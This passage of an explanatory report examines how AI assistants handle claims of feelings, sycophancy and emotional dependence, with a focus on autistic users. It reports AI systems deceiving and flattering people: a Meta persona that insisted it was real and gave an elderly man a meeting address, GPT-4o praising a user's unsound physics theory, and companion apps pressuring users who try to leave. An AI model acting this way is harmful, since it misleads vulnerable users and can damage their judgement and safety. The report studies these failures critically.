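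| "No. Nothing happens in this chat until you write, so I wasn't waiting for you." | Yes, if the product runs no background tasks | The user was wrong to ask, or doesn't matter |

The claim to have feelings is the worst of the four, because a literal reader has no reason to dismiss it as politeness. It could also make someone feel guilty for spending a weekend with friends.

The flat denial, "I have no feelings", is much closer to the truth. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, which Freire and colleagues cite, 82% rejected or leaned against the idea that current AI systems were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. That survey predates today's assistants. In a more recent one, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, but a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034. These figures support considerable doubt that AI has feelings,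 but not certainty that it has none.

Saying "I don't know" can also mislead, because someone may reasonably take it to mean that the chances are about even, which is far from what most of these experts believed. The reply also raises a hard question about consciousness without answering the easier one of what the program was doing on Tuesday night. If Vicente and colleagues are right that autistic people are often less certain about what a speaker means, an open-ended answer could leave them worrying for longer.

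The factual account is the best starting point, but it needs some warmth. An assistant could write: "No. Nothing happens in this chat until you write, so I wasn't waiting for you or feeling lonely. You haven't done anything wrong by being away. How did the interview go?" The reassurance matters because a person who asks this question may feel guilty. The closing question shows interest in the user without claiming an emotion. Nobody has tested this wording with autistic readers.

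This approach works for "Do you miss me?" because the question is about a time when the assistant wasn't doing anything for the user. "Are you enjoying this conversation?" is harder because the model is active while it answers. The assistant should say that it doesn't know whether it has experiences, that many experts doubt that it does, and that saying "I enjoy this" wouldn't settle the question. It can say this in two or three sentences, and only when someone asks.

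The assistant should take the same care when it uses saved information about the user. "I've been thinking about your sister" describes something that didn't happen. "I have a saved note that your sister was in hospital. How is she?" is just as considerate, and it tells the user where the information came from. Small courtesies such as "I'm glad that helped" are less of a problem because few people would act differently after reading them, though "That's good news" makes no claim about the assistant's feelings.

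### What developers tell their assistants to say

Companies differ sharply on this. Paradot, a companion app, has marketed its characters as AI beings with their own emotions and consciousness. A customer who takes the advertisement literally will expect a companion that can be hurt, and will have no reason to doubt it when it says it is hurt.

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the question of consciousness open. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any inner experience. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in appropriate contexts instead of hiding them. But Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's statements about its own consciousness as evidence, because Claude learned from text in which people describe theirs. Claude also must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

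Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has told the assistant not to claim confidently that it has or lacks subjective experience. If a user presses the point, the assistant should explain that people disagree about whether AI can have such experience. Under this guidance, "I missed you so much" and "I have no feelings" would both be mistakes.

Anthropic's approach makes it easier for a literal reader to misunderstand. If Claude writes "I find this fascinating", the user can't tell whether that is a figure of speech, a report of an inner state or a habit learned from human writing. Anthropic allows such language because a model trained to hide its internal states might become less honest in other ways. But the assistant should explain the phrase if a user asks about it.

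Written guidelines also don't guarantee what a product will do, because the business that runs it can add a persona. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. Replacing a short persona description with one of about 200 words generally made them less likely to do so, especially in role-play, even when the longer description gave no instructions about such questions. Adding the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" had uneven results. For models from the company Hume, it consistently increased disclosure when the question was typed but made almost no difference when it was spoken.

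The assistant therefore needs to make clear when it stops role-playing. If a user asks for a character who misses them, the assistant can write that character's lines. But if the user steps out of the story to ask, "Do you really miss me?", the assistant should answer as itself. If it can't tell whether the question is part of the story, it should answer honestly, because that is safer for a user who takes its words literally, and the story can continue afterwards.

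### When a chatbot said it was real

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He set out to catch a train there, fell on the way and died after three days on life support.

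The case shows why a general notice can't make up for a false answer. The conversation began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. When he later had doubts, only the chatbot answered him. A truthful reply then would have contradicted both the claim to be a person and the invitation. The case does not concern autism, and a single death can't show how often chatbots mislead people in this way.

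### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

New York and California both require some companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. An earlier bill in the New York State Assembly (2025) would also have required operators to state in the notice that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The enacted wording leaves this out, so it doesn't require companies to take a position on AI feelings.

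California's rule for adults is narrower than New York's, which requires a notice whether or not anyone would be fooled. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires a notice if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. That test may not help someone who is easier to mislead than most. Operators have further duties towards users they know to be children, including recurring notices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the law also lets people who have been harmed sue the operator.

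Both states passed stricter rules in 2026 that protect children but not autistic adults. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York has banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, including suggestions that the chatbot is real. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California will make chatbot developers assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's new laws also limit children's chatbot sessions.

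In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could do harm (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They argue that people who deliberately seek out a chatbot already know what it is, and that reminders may add to the distress of those who are isolated. Someone who turned to a chatbot because nobody else was available might read "you are not talking to a human" as a comment on their life. The two researchers don't oppose all reminders, but they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026).

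Two experiments support the first part of their argument. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no label knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. For some, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" stayed on the screen throughout. The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, or what they planned to do about the conflict.

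Neither experiment tested the claim that reminders hurt isolated people. Each participant had a single conversation, most were not chosen for being lonely, and nobody received a notice every three hours for weeks. A useful trial would randomly assign regular users of companion chatbots to different reminders and measure their distress, reliance on the chatbot and contact with other people. It would need to include users who take the notice literally, since they might find it more useful or more upsetting than others would.

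A notice may work better if people learn something new from it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* also tested a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade the user, and this did reduce persuasion. Information about a chatbot's purpose could be particularly useful to autistic people. *Advertising to the spectrum* (Verrette and Bentley, 2025) compared 83 autistic people with 79 others. The autistic group was less likely to recognise high-pressure sales messages as advertising and more likely to feel anxious and stressed by them, though no more willing to click on them. If a companion app says "Don't leave me" to keep a customer online, the customer can't learn that motive from a notice that reads "this is AI".

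Freire and colleagues describe three other ways to make it clear that a chatbot is artificial, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses them. Developers could explain the system before someone starts using it, regularly invite users to adjust its personality, or have it break character from time to time. An explanation at the start seems the gentlest, because it comes before the user has formed a bond. Adjusting the personality gives people control, but frequent changes could unsettle someone who values consistency. Breaking character during a painful conversation could feel like rejection.

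Explaining how a chatbot works won't necessarily make people less attached to it. In one study cited by Freire and colleagues, students felt closer to Amazon's Alexa and thought it was more intelligent after week-long programming workshops. Explanations should therefore aim to prevent false beliefs that could lead to harm. For someone who lives alone and uses a companion chatbot, "This is an AI. It can't notice if you are ill or call for help" is more useful than another reminder that it isn't human.

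## How should the assistant agree, praise and disagree?

An assistant should agree with users when it has grounds to, and tell them clearly when it thinks they are wrong. In three experiments with 2,405 people, replies that took the user's side made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The published article gives no separate results for autistic people. But many autistic users value AI advice because they see it as objective, and in one of the experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

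### Why assistants agree too much

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people rate replies that agree with them more highly, so training a model on those ratings rewards agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of training. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the company scores them using several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

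The result depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while an agreeable one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 8.2 to 6.6. If accuracy makes up 40%, the agreeable reply scores higher, 7.8 to 6.6.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

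Some of OpenAI's expert testers said an updated version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, three days after completing the release (it withdrew GPT-4o itself later). The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *30th April 2025*). It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release.

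Most sycophancy may begin before a model learns from user ratings, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of text, then teach it to imitate sample replies, and finally train it on preferences, using pairs of better and worse replies. On a test of personal advice, SmolLM3 scored 41.2% for sycophancy after pre-training, 76.6% after learning from sample replies and 74.2% after preference training. Across all three models and three tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

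Large commercial models may develop differently. Both accounts could also be true, because sample replies could introduce sycophancy and user ratings could then strengthen it. Developers who want a less sycophantic assistant should therefore check the replies it learns to imitate as well as the ratings.

### How agreeable are recent models?

Recent models rarely fail simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on cases such as a question with a false premise or a user who disputes a correct answer. The sycophancy rate was 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and test. The researchers concluded that the tests had become too easy for these models.

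Open flattery may also have declined. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes an earlier study that rated the intensity of praise and sycophancy in long conversations. The average rating for ChatGPT fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

Klem and Peters tested social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when criticism is warranted. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In 1,000 of the posts, readers had decided the writer was at fault. Another 1,000 conflicts were each described from both sides. The table shows the four forms of sycophancy they measured. The last column is an inference about literal readers that the study did not test.

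| Form | What the assistant does | What a literal reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Calls the user's feelings or behaviour understandable | "I was right" |
| Indirectness | Softens its criticism or guidance | "There is no real problem" |
| Framing | Accepts the user's description of events | "The assistant has checked my account" |
| Moral sycophancy | Sides with whichever person is asking | "An impartial judge agrees with me" |

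The researchers compared ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their public apps and through the direct connections that developers use. Sycophancy was generally more common in the apps. The largest odds ratio was 7.56, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 65%. DeepSeek was an exception on moral sycophancy, siding with both people in 43% of conflicts in its app but in 82.3% through the developer connection.

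Companies often give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which might explain the difference, but the study didn't isolate the cause. It suggests that published scores can understate the sycophancy the public sees. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which mainly tested models through developer connections. Developers should test the app that autistic users will use.

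### What agreement does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

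The researchers then ran three experiments to test how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

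| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. If a company chose between the two chatbots by asking users, it would probably pick the one that harmed their judgement more.

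Neither warm wording nor an AI label changed how much agreement affected people's judgement. The label result matches Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about a permanent "not human" banner.

These experiments probably overstate the effect of agreement alone because they compared it with criticism, which may have made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason to feel they were right. The participants were all in the United States and had only one conversation each.

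The main article doesn't break down any result by autism, ADHD or other neurodivergence. The effects held after the researchers accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, which suggests most people are susceptible. But in the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* cites earlier work in which many autistic users valued AI advice for being objective, non-judgmental and supportive. Together, these findings suggest unearned agreement could mislead autistic users more than others, though no experiment has tested this.

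Some of the posts that Ma and colleagues collected show the risk of an assistant agreeing too readily. One autistic user asked ChatGPT to help them "distinguish reality from distortion" when they suspected that someone was manipulating them. An assistant that accepts every account would confirm that suspicion whether or not it was true. Another user said that a questionnaire from ChatGPT had confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. A careful assistant would have explained that a questionnaire can be a reason to seek an assessment but can't establish whether someone is autistic.

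### The case of Jacob Irwin

Jacob Irwin, an autistic man from Wisconsin, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* sets out his allegations. Irwin worked in cybersecurity and had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for his job. In spring 2025, some months after a breakup, he began discussing physics with it and came to believe he had found a way to travel faster than light.

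The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1151* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Irwin "had asked ChatGPT to find flaws" in his theory. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that the theory was among the most robust of its kind and added, "That's not hype. That's the truth." After a talk with his mother grounded him, ChatGPT allegedly told him she had looked at him "like you were still 12". His lawyers say he sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours in May.

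Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025. According to the complaint, he had no earlier psychiatric history, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". When he returned to ChatGPT in July, it allegedly used its saved memories to greet him as "you glorious maniac".

If the quoted messages are genuine, they show that a user can ask for criticism and still receive praise. Such praise is especially risky for a literal reader. Someone might dismiss "brilliant!" as politeness, but "That's not hype" explicitly denies that the praise is exaggerated. Developers can test for this failure by giving a model an unsound theory, asking it to find the faults, and continuing the conversation for hundreds of messages.

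A single case can't show how often this happens or prove that ChatGPT caused the illness. Mania can make a person stop sleeping and write constantly, so the surge in messages may have been partly a symptom. The case also can't show that autism made Irwin more vulnerable, because that would require comparing him with similar users who aren't autistic. The sycophantic April update can't fully explain what happened, because OpenAI had withdrawn it before the most intense exchanges in May.

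Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT what had gone wrong. It listed several failures, including not bringing him back to reality sooner, and the complaint treats this as an admission. But a model that tends to agree with people is likely to say it failed when someone asks it to explain its failures. The original messages are much better evidence. The complaint is also one side's argument, so its claims need checking. For example, it wrongly describes Cheng and colleagues' experiments as OpenAI's own research.

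*Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025), a report for ABC News, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The suit was one of seven new complaints against the company in November 2025. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

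### Advice that people like and advice that helps

An assistant that doesn't flatter people can still give advice they like more than they should. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic adults to discuss their own communication problems at work with Paprika, a chatbot running on GPT-4, and Pepper, a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot. The pretence let participants criticise Pepper's replies without worrying about hurting a person's feelings.

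Nine of the 11 preferred Paprika. On average, participants rated it 5.75 out of 7 for helpfulness and the student 4.2. Many liked Paprika's numbered steps and quick answers, and some liked its earnest tone. One said, "It's awfully earnest, and I don't get that a lot." The student often asked for more details, which seven participants found off-putting. Paprika tended to guess the details and answer at once, and four participants said these guesses made them less confident in its advice.

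A counsellor who trains autistic students for work then reviewed the conversations. She called some of Paprika's advice perfect, such as a suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor. But other replies worried her. Paprika told people to be "approachable" without explaining how. It also tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well, so a user whose supervisor refused a request would have no plan.

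Neither the counsellor's doubts nor the participants' ratings prove whether the advice was good, because nobody followed the participants to find out what happened when they used it. Jang and colleagues point out that practitioners may encourage autistic people to fit in who would rather be themselves. Since Pepper was a student, the study can't show that autistic workers would prefer a chatbot to an experienced job coach.

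A better test would be to ask participants a few weeks later whether they had followed the advice, whether it had got them what they wanted and what problems it had caused. In the meantime, an assistant can keep the clear steps and patient tone that people liked while fixing the faults the counsellor found. If the answer depends on a missing detail, it should ask one short question and explain why. When it helps someone prepare for a meeting, it should also cover what to do if the other person says no.

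### Three replies to a flawed plan

Suppose a user plans to resign on Friday and make keyboards for a living. They sold 14 last month at £180 each, which brought in £2,520, and their bills are £1,900. They mention that the parts for each keyboard cost £95, but they haven't subtracted this. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

- Inflated: "What a brilliant plan! You've found your calling, and the numbers speak for themselves. Go for it!"
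- Blunt: "This won't work. You've confused income with profit."
- Specific: "My advice is not to resign on Friday, because last month's sales wouldn't cover your bills. You're right that people will pay £180 for your keyboards. But after £1,330 for parts, you'd have £1,190 left, which is £710 less than you need, before tax and postage. I'm sure about that calculation if your figures are correct. I'm much less sure how many you'll sell in future, because I've only seen one month. I'd change my view if you had sold well over 23 a month for several months, or had enough savings to cover the gap. Would you like to work out how many you could make while keeping your job?"

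The inflated reply is the most dangerous, because a literal reader could take "the numbers speak for themselves" to mean that the assistant has checked them. The blunt reply is far better, since it could stop the person from resigning, but "This won't work" is too broad. Selling keyboards might support this person if sales were higher, and the person has to guess whether the problem is the product, the price or the date.

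The specific reply opens with the advice and bases its praise on the fact that customers have paid the price. It also separates what the assistant knows from what it doesn't. "I'm 80% sure this won't work" would hide the difference between an arithmetic error, which is certain, and a sales forecast, which is mostly guesswork.

A disagreement is easier to resolve if the assistant says what would change its view. If the user replies that they have a year's savings, that is new evidence and the assistant should reconsider. If they only repeat that they feel ready, changing its view would be sycophantic, so it should keep its advice and acknowledge that the decision is theirs.

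People learn very little from general praise if the assistant gives it to nearly everyone. If half of all plans are good, and an assistant praises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, a plan it praises has only a 53% chance of being good. If it praised just 20% of the bad plans, the chance would rise to 82%. Users who want encouragement therefore also benefit when the assistant sometimes withholds it.

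### What if criticism hurts?

Some people are very sensitive to rejection and may take a correction as a judgement on themselves. *Reimagining Support* (2025), which surveyed 200 autistic adults about using AI to cope with negative self-talk, says that such self-talk is common among autistic people and increases anxiety and depression. One of Jang and colleagues' participants said of her problems at work, "The common denominator is me." A blunt reply could strengthen that belief or stop her from asking for help again.

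This is a good reason to criticise carefully, but hiding a serious fault would only postpone the hurt. The person with the keyboards would discover the missing £710 after giving up a salary. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, warm wording didn't change how agreement or criticism affected people's judgement, so an assistant should be able to sound kind and still be honest. Developers still need to check that it stays honest, because Klem and Peters cite evidence that making a model warmer can make it more sycophantic.

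Ma and colleagues propose separating emotional validation from fact-checking. Suppose nobody answered a user's message, and the user writes that all their colleagues must hate them. "Your feelings are valid" is risky, since a literal reader may take it as agreement that the colleagues hate them. The assistant could acknowledge the hurt without confirming the explanation: "It hurts when nobody answers. I can't tell from one message whether your colleagues dislike you. They may have been busy, or may not have realised that you wanted a reply. Has this happened before?"

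Honest feedback will sometimes be a relief. A person who tends to blame themselves may ask how to apologise for requesting written instructions, and the assistant should say that the request was reasonable and needs no apology. An assistant that always urged users to make peace would be as unreliable as one that always took their side, particularly for autistic people, who may have heard for years that every misunderstanding is their fault.

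Users can also decide how they receive criticism. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default can't suit everyone. An assistant could offer to begin with strengths or with the main problem, and to raise one problem at a time. It shouldn't soften its feedback just because someone mentions autism, since that mention can already make its advice over-cautious. No setting should let it leave out a fault that could endanger the user's health, home or income.

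If someone is very upset and doesn't have to decide anything today, the assistant can say that it sees a problem with their plan and offer to go through it tomorrow. It shouldn't call the plan good in the meantime.

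## How can the assistant limit dependence without withdrawing support?

An assistant can limit dependence by letting users leave without pressure, helping them talk to the people in their lives, and being specific when it suggests other help. It should keep responding throughout. In trials with general users, talking to a chatbot eased loneliness briefly but brought little lasting benefit, and ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. None of these trials has separate results for autistic people. Some autistic people have few others to turn to, and a user who takes words literally may hear "you should talk to someone else" as a dismissal.

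### When reliance becomes overreliance

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or help managing feelings. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, don't regard this as a problem in itself. They use "overreliance" for reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. A nurse who tells Claude about every hard shift relies on it. If she can no longer decide whether she was right to be upset until Claude tells her, she may be relying on it too much.

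Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy separates how a person relies on a chatbot from any harm that results. It lists 14 behaviours that can appear in a user's messages and 35 harms to the individual, to a particular relationship or to the person's wider social life. They applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out conversations that were purely role-play. They then tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours.

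The percentages in the table are out of the 72 conversations that contained at least one of the behaviours. The detection score, F1, combines how many real cases a model catches with how many of its flags are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour | Share of the 72 conversations | Best detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a friend or partner | 80.6% | 0.70 |
| Sharing private matters | 48.6% | 0.85 |
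| Trusting its personal advice | 30.6% | 0.91 |
| Relying on it for comfort | 22.2% | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or make important personal decisions | 18.1% | 0.93 |
| Picking up emotions from its replies | 12.5% | 0.91 |
| Distress when it departs from its expected role | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| Hurt or anger after a conflict with it | 8.3% | 0.78 |
| Calling it irreplaceable or uniquely understanding | 6.9% | 0.96 |
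| Needing other people less because of it | 6.9% | 0 |
| Feeling less alone because it fills a gap in human contact | 5.6% | 1.00 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| Fear or grief about losing it or seeing it change | 2.8% | 0.96 |
| Returning repeatedly despite trying to stop | 1.4% | 0 |

The 72 conversations made up 63.2% of the total, but only 12 conversations (10.5%) contained a visible harm. The most common behaviours are also things people do with any confidant, so one of them alone is weak evidence of overreliance. Five conversations contained 60.7% of all the messages showing overreliance-related behaviour.

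The models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. The other two, needing other people less and being unable to stop, are among the clearest signs of overreliance. They were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second.

The scores would probably fall in a real product, where real cases would be rarer than in the test, which included one for every four other messages. Claims that the AI was irreplaceable, for example, appeared only 16 times in 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector catches 15 of those 16 and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining messages. It would raise about one false alarm in the test but about 127 across all the messages, where only 11% of its flags would be right.

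A detector for overreliance might wrongly flag autistic users more often than others. Someone who likes consistency may object when a chatbot changes its tone, and the detector could count this as distress about the chatbot's role. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether that happens. They warn that monitoring for overreliance means analysing very intimate conversations, and that interrupting a relationship the user finds supportive can do harm.

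They recommend looking for recurring patterns and starting with mild responses. If a user keeps asking the assistant to judge their feelings, it could ask for their view before giving its own. "What do you think?" might sound like a refusal to answer, so the assistant could write, "I'll tell you what I think. First, which option were you leaning towards?"

### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

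AI companions do reduce loneliness for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness before and after people spent 15 minutes on different activities.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
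| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each, and the person on the other end was a stranger, not a friend. In a longer trial with 922 people, one group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which is different from being less lonely at the end of the week. Another experiment suggested that the relief came mainly from feeling heard, so an assistant that limits dependence should still try to help users feel heard.

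Trials that lasted longer found less benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against companions being inherently addictive.

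Kirk and colleagues, whose warm chatbots increased attachment without improving wellbeing, also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. After four weeks, those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics (by 8.6 points out of 100) and had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). A non-randomised comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the personal conversations did no direct harm and that the political ones helped a little.

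### Which effects come from the chatbot, and which from heavy use?

The best-known trial on dependence is a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

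The table shows regression coefficients, where a minus sign means less of the problem.

| Comparison | Who decided? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Researchers, at random | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
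| More time per day | The participant | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row shows only a correlation. People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, but the extra time may not have been the cause. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose best friend moved away in the second week could have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

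The first three rows are stronger but imperfect evidence. Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for time spent, which the conditions themselves affected. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer.

Across all conditions, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain both. It also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because the average was 5.32 minutes a day and the highest was under 28. Fang and colleagues looked at whether gender, age, attachment style and earlier chatbot use made a difference, but don't report a result for autism.

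Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations went with less dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found that they went with more reliance. These results seem to conflict, but the first trial compared personal conversations with ones where people chose the topic freely, and the second compared them with conversations about politics. Fang and colleagues also found that, among people who chatted for longer, non-personal topics were more strongly linked to emotional dependence than freely chosen ones. A developer therefore can't assume that avoiding emotional subjects will prevent dependence.

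Using AI for practical tasks may also affect people's social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

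Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations and saw people in person more often (by 0.18). Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. The 14-day group's mood and broader wellbeing did not improve significantly.

These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depended on it most may not have enrolled. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group.

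Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the reduction didn't depend on how much time they spent with ChatGPT each day. A pop-up after an hour's use may therefore reach the wrong people. The assistant could instead mention another person when that person could help. If a user asks why a colleague's spreadsheet leaves out March, it can suggest likely reasons and add that the colleague may know.

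*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, supports the same conclusion. It found that sustained use of chatbots for company predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The study can't establish cause, and only 439 of the users answered the second survey, about a year later.

### Should autistic people use chatbots for company?

A review by Hollis and colleagues supports the view that AI companionship can ease loneliness when social settings are inaccessible. An autistic person may want friends but be unable to bear a noisy pub, or may have given up on a club where people mocked them. Some people also use AI companions to prepare for human contact. Elías López, who appears in Scientific American's article on AI companions for autistic people, practised with Paradot.

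Catherine Lord, a psychologist who helped develop a standard autism assessment, and Lynn Koegel, who led the Noora trial, are more cautious. They want professionals to guide this kind of use, and want proof that it helps.

The disagreement depends partly on what the chatbot replaces. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study had relatives and coworkers they could ask for help. An autistic adult who gives up ChatGPT might enjoy asking people instead, or might ask a coworker a blunt question and get a cold reply. Someone with nobody to ask is closer to the "doing nothing" group in De Freitas and colleagues' study, whose loneliness rose within 15 minutes. But a companion chatbot that makes an evening bearable could also make it easier to put off looking for a quieter club.

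Lord and Koegel's standard is right for a company that wants to market a chatbot as a treatment for loneliness or a way to build social skills. It is too strict for an adult's private conversations, and it leaves open how an assistant should respond to a lonely person now. The assistant can offer company and practice without claiming that either is therapy. To learn how chatbot use affects autistic adults, researchers would need to follow them for months, include some with very little human contact, and measure both loneliness and time spent with other people.

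### How to say goodbye

A user who wants to end a conversation should be able to. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. They used GPT-4o to imitate a user for four messages, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each of six apps.

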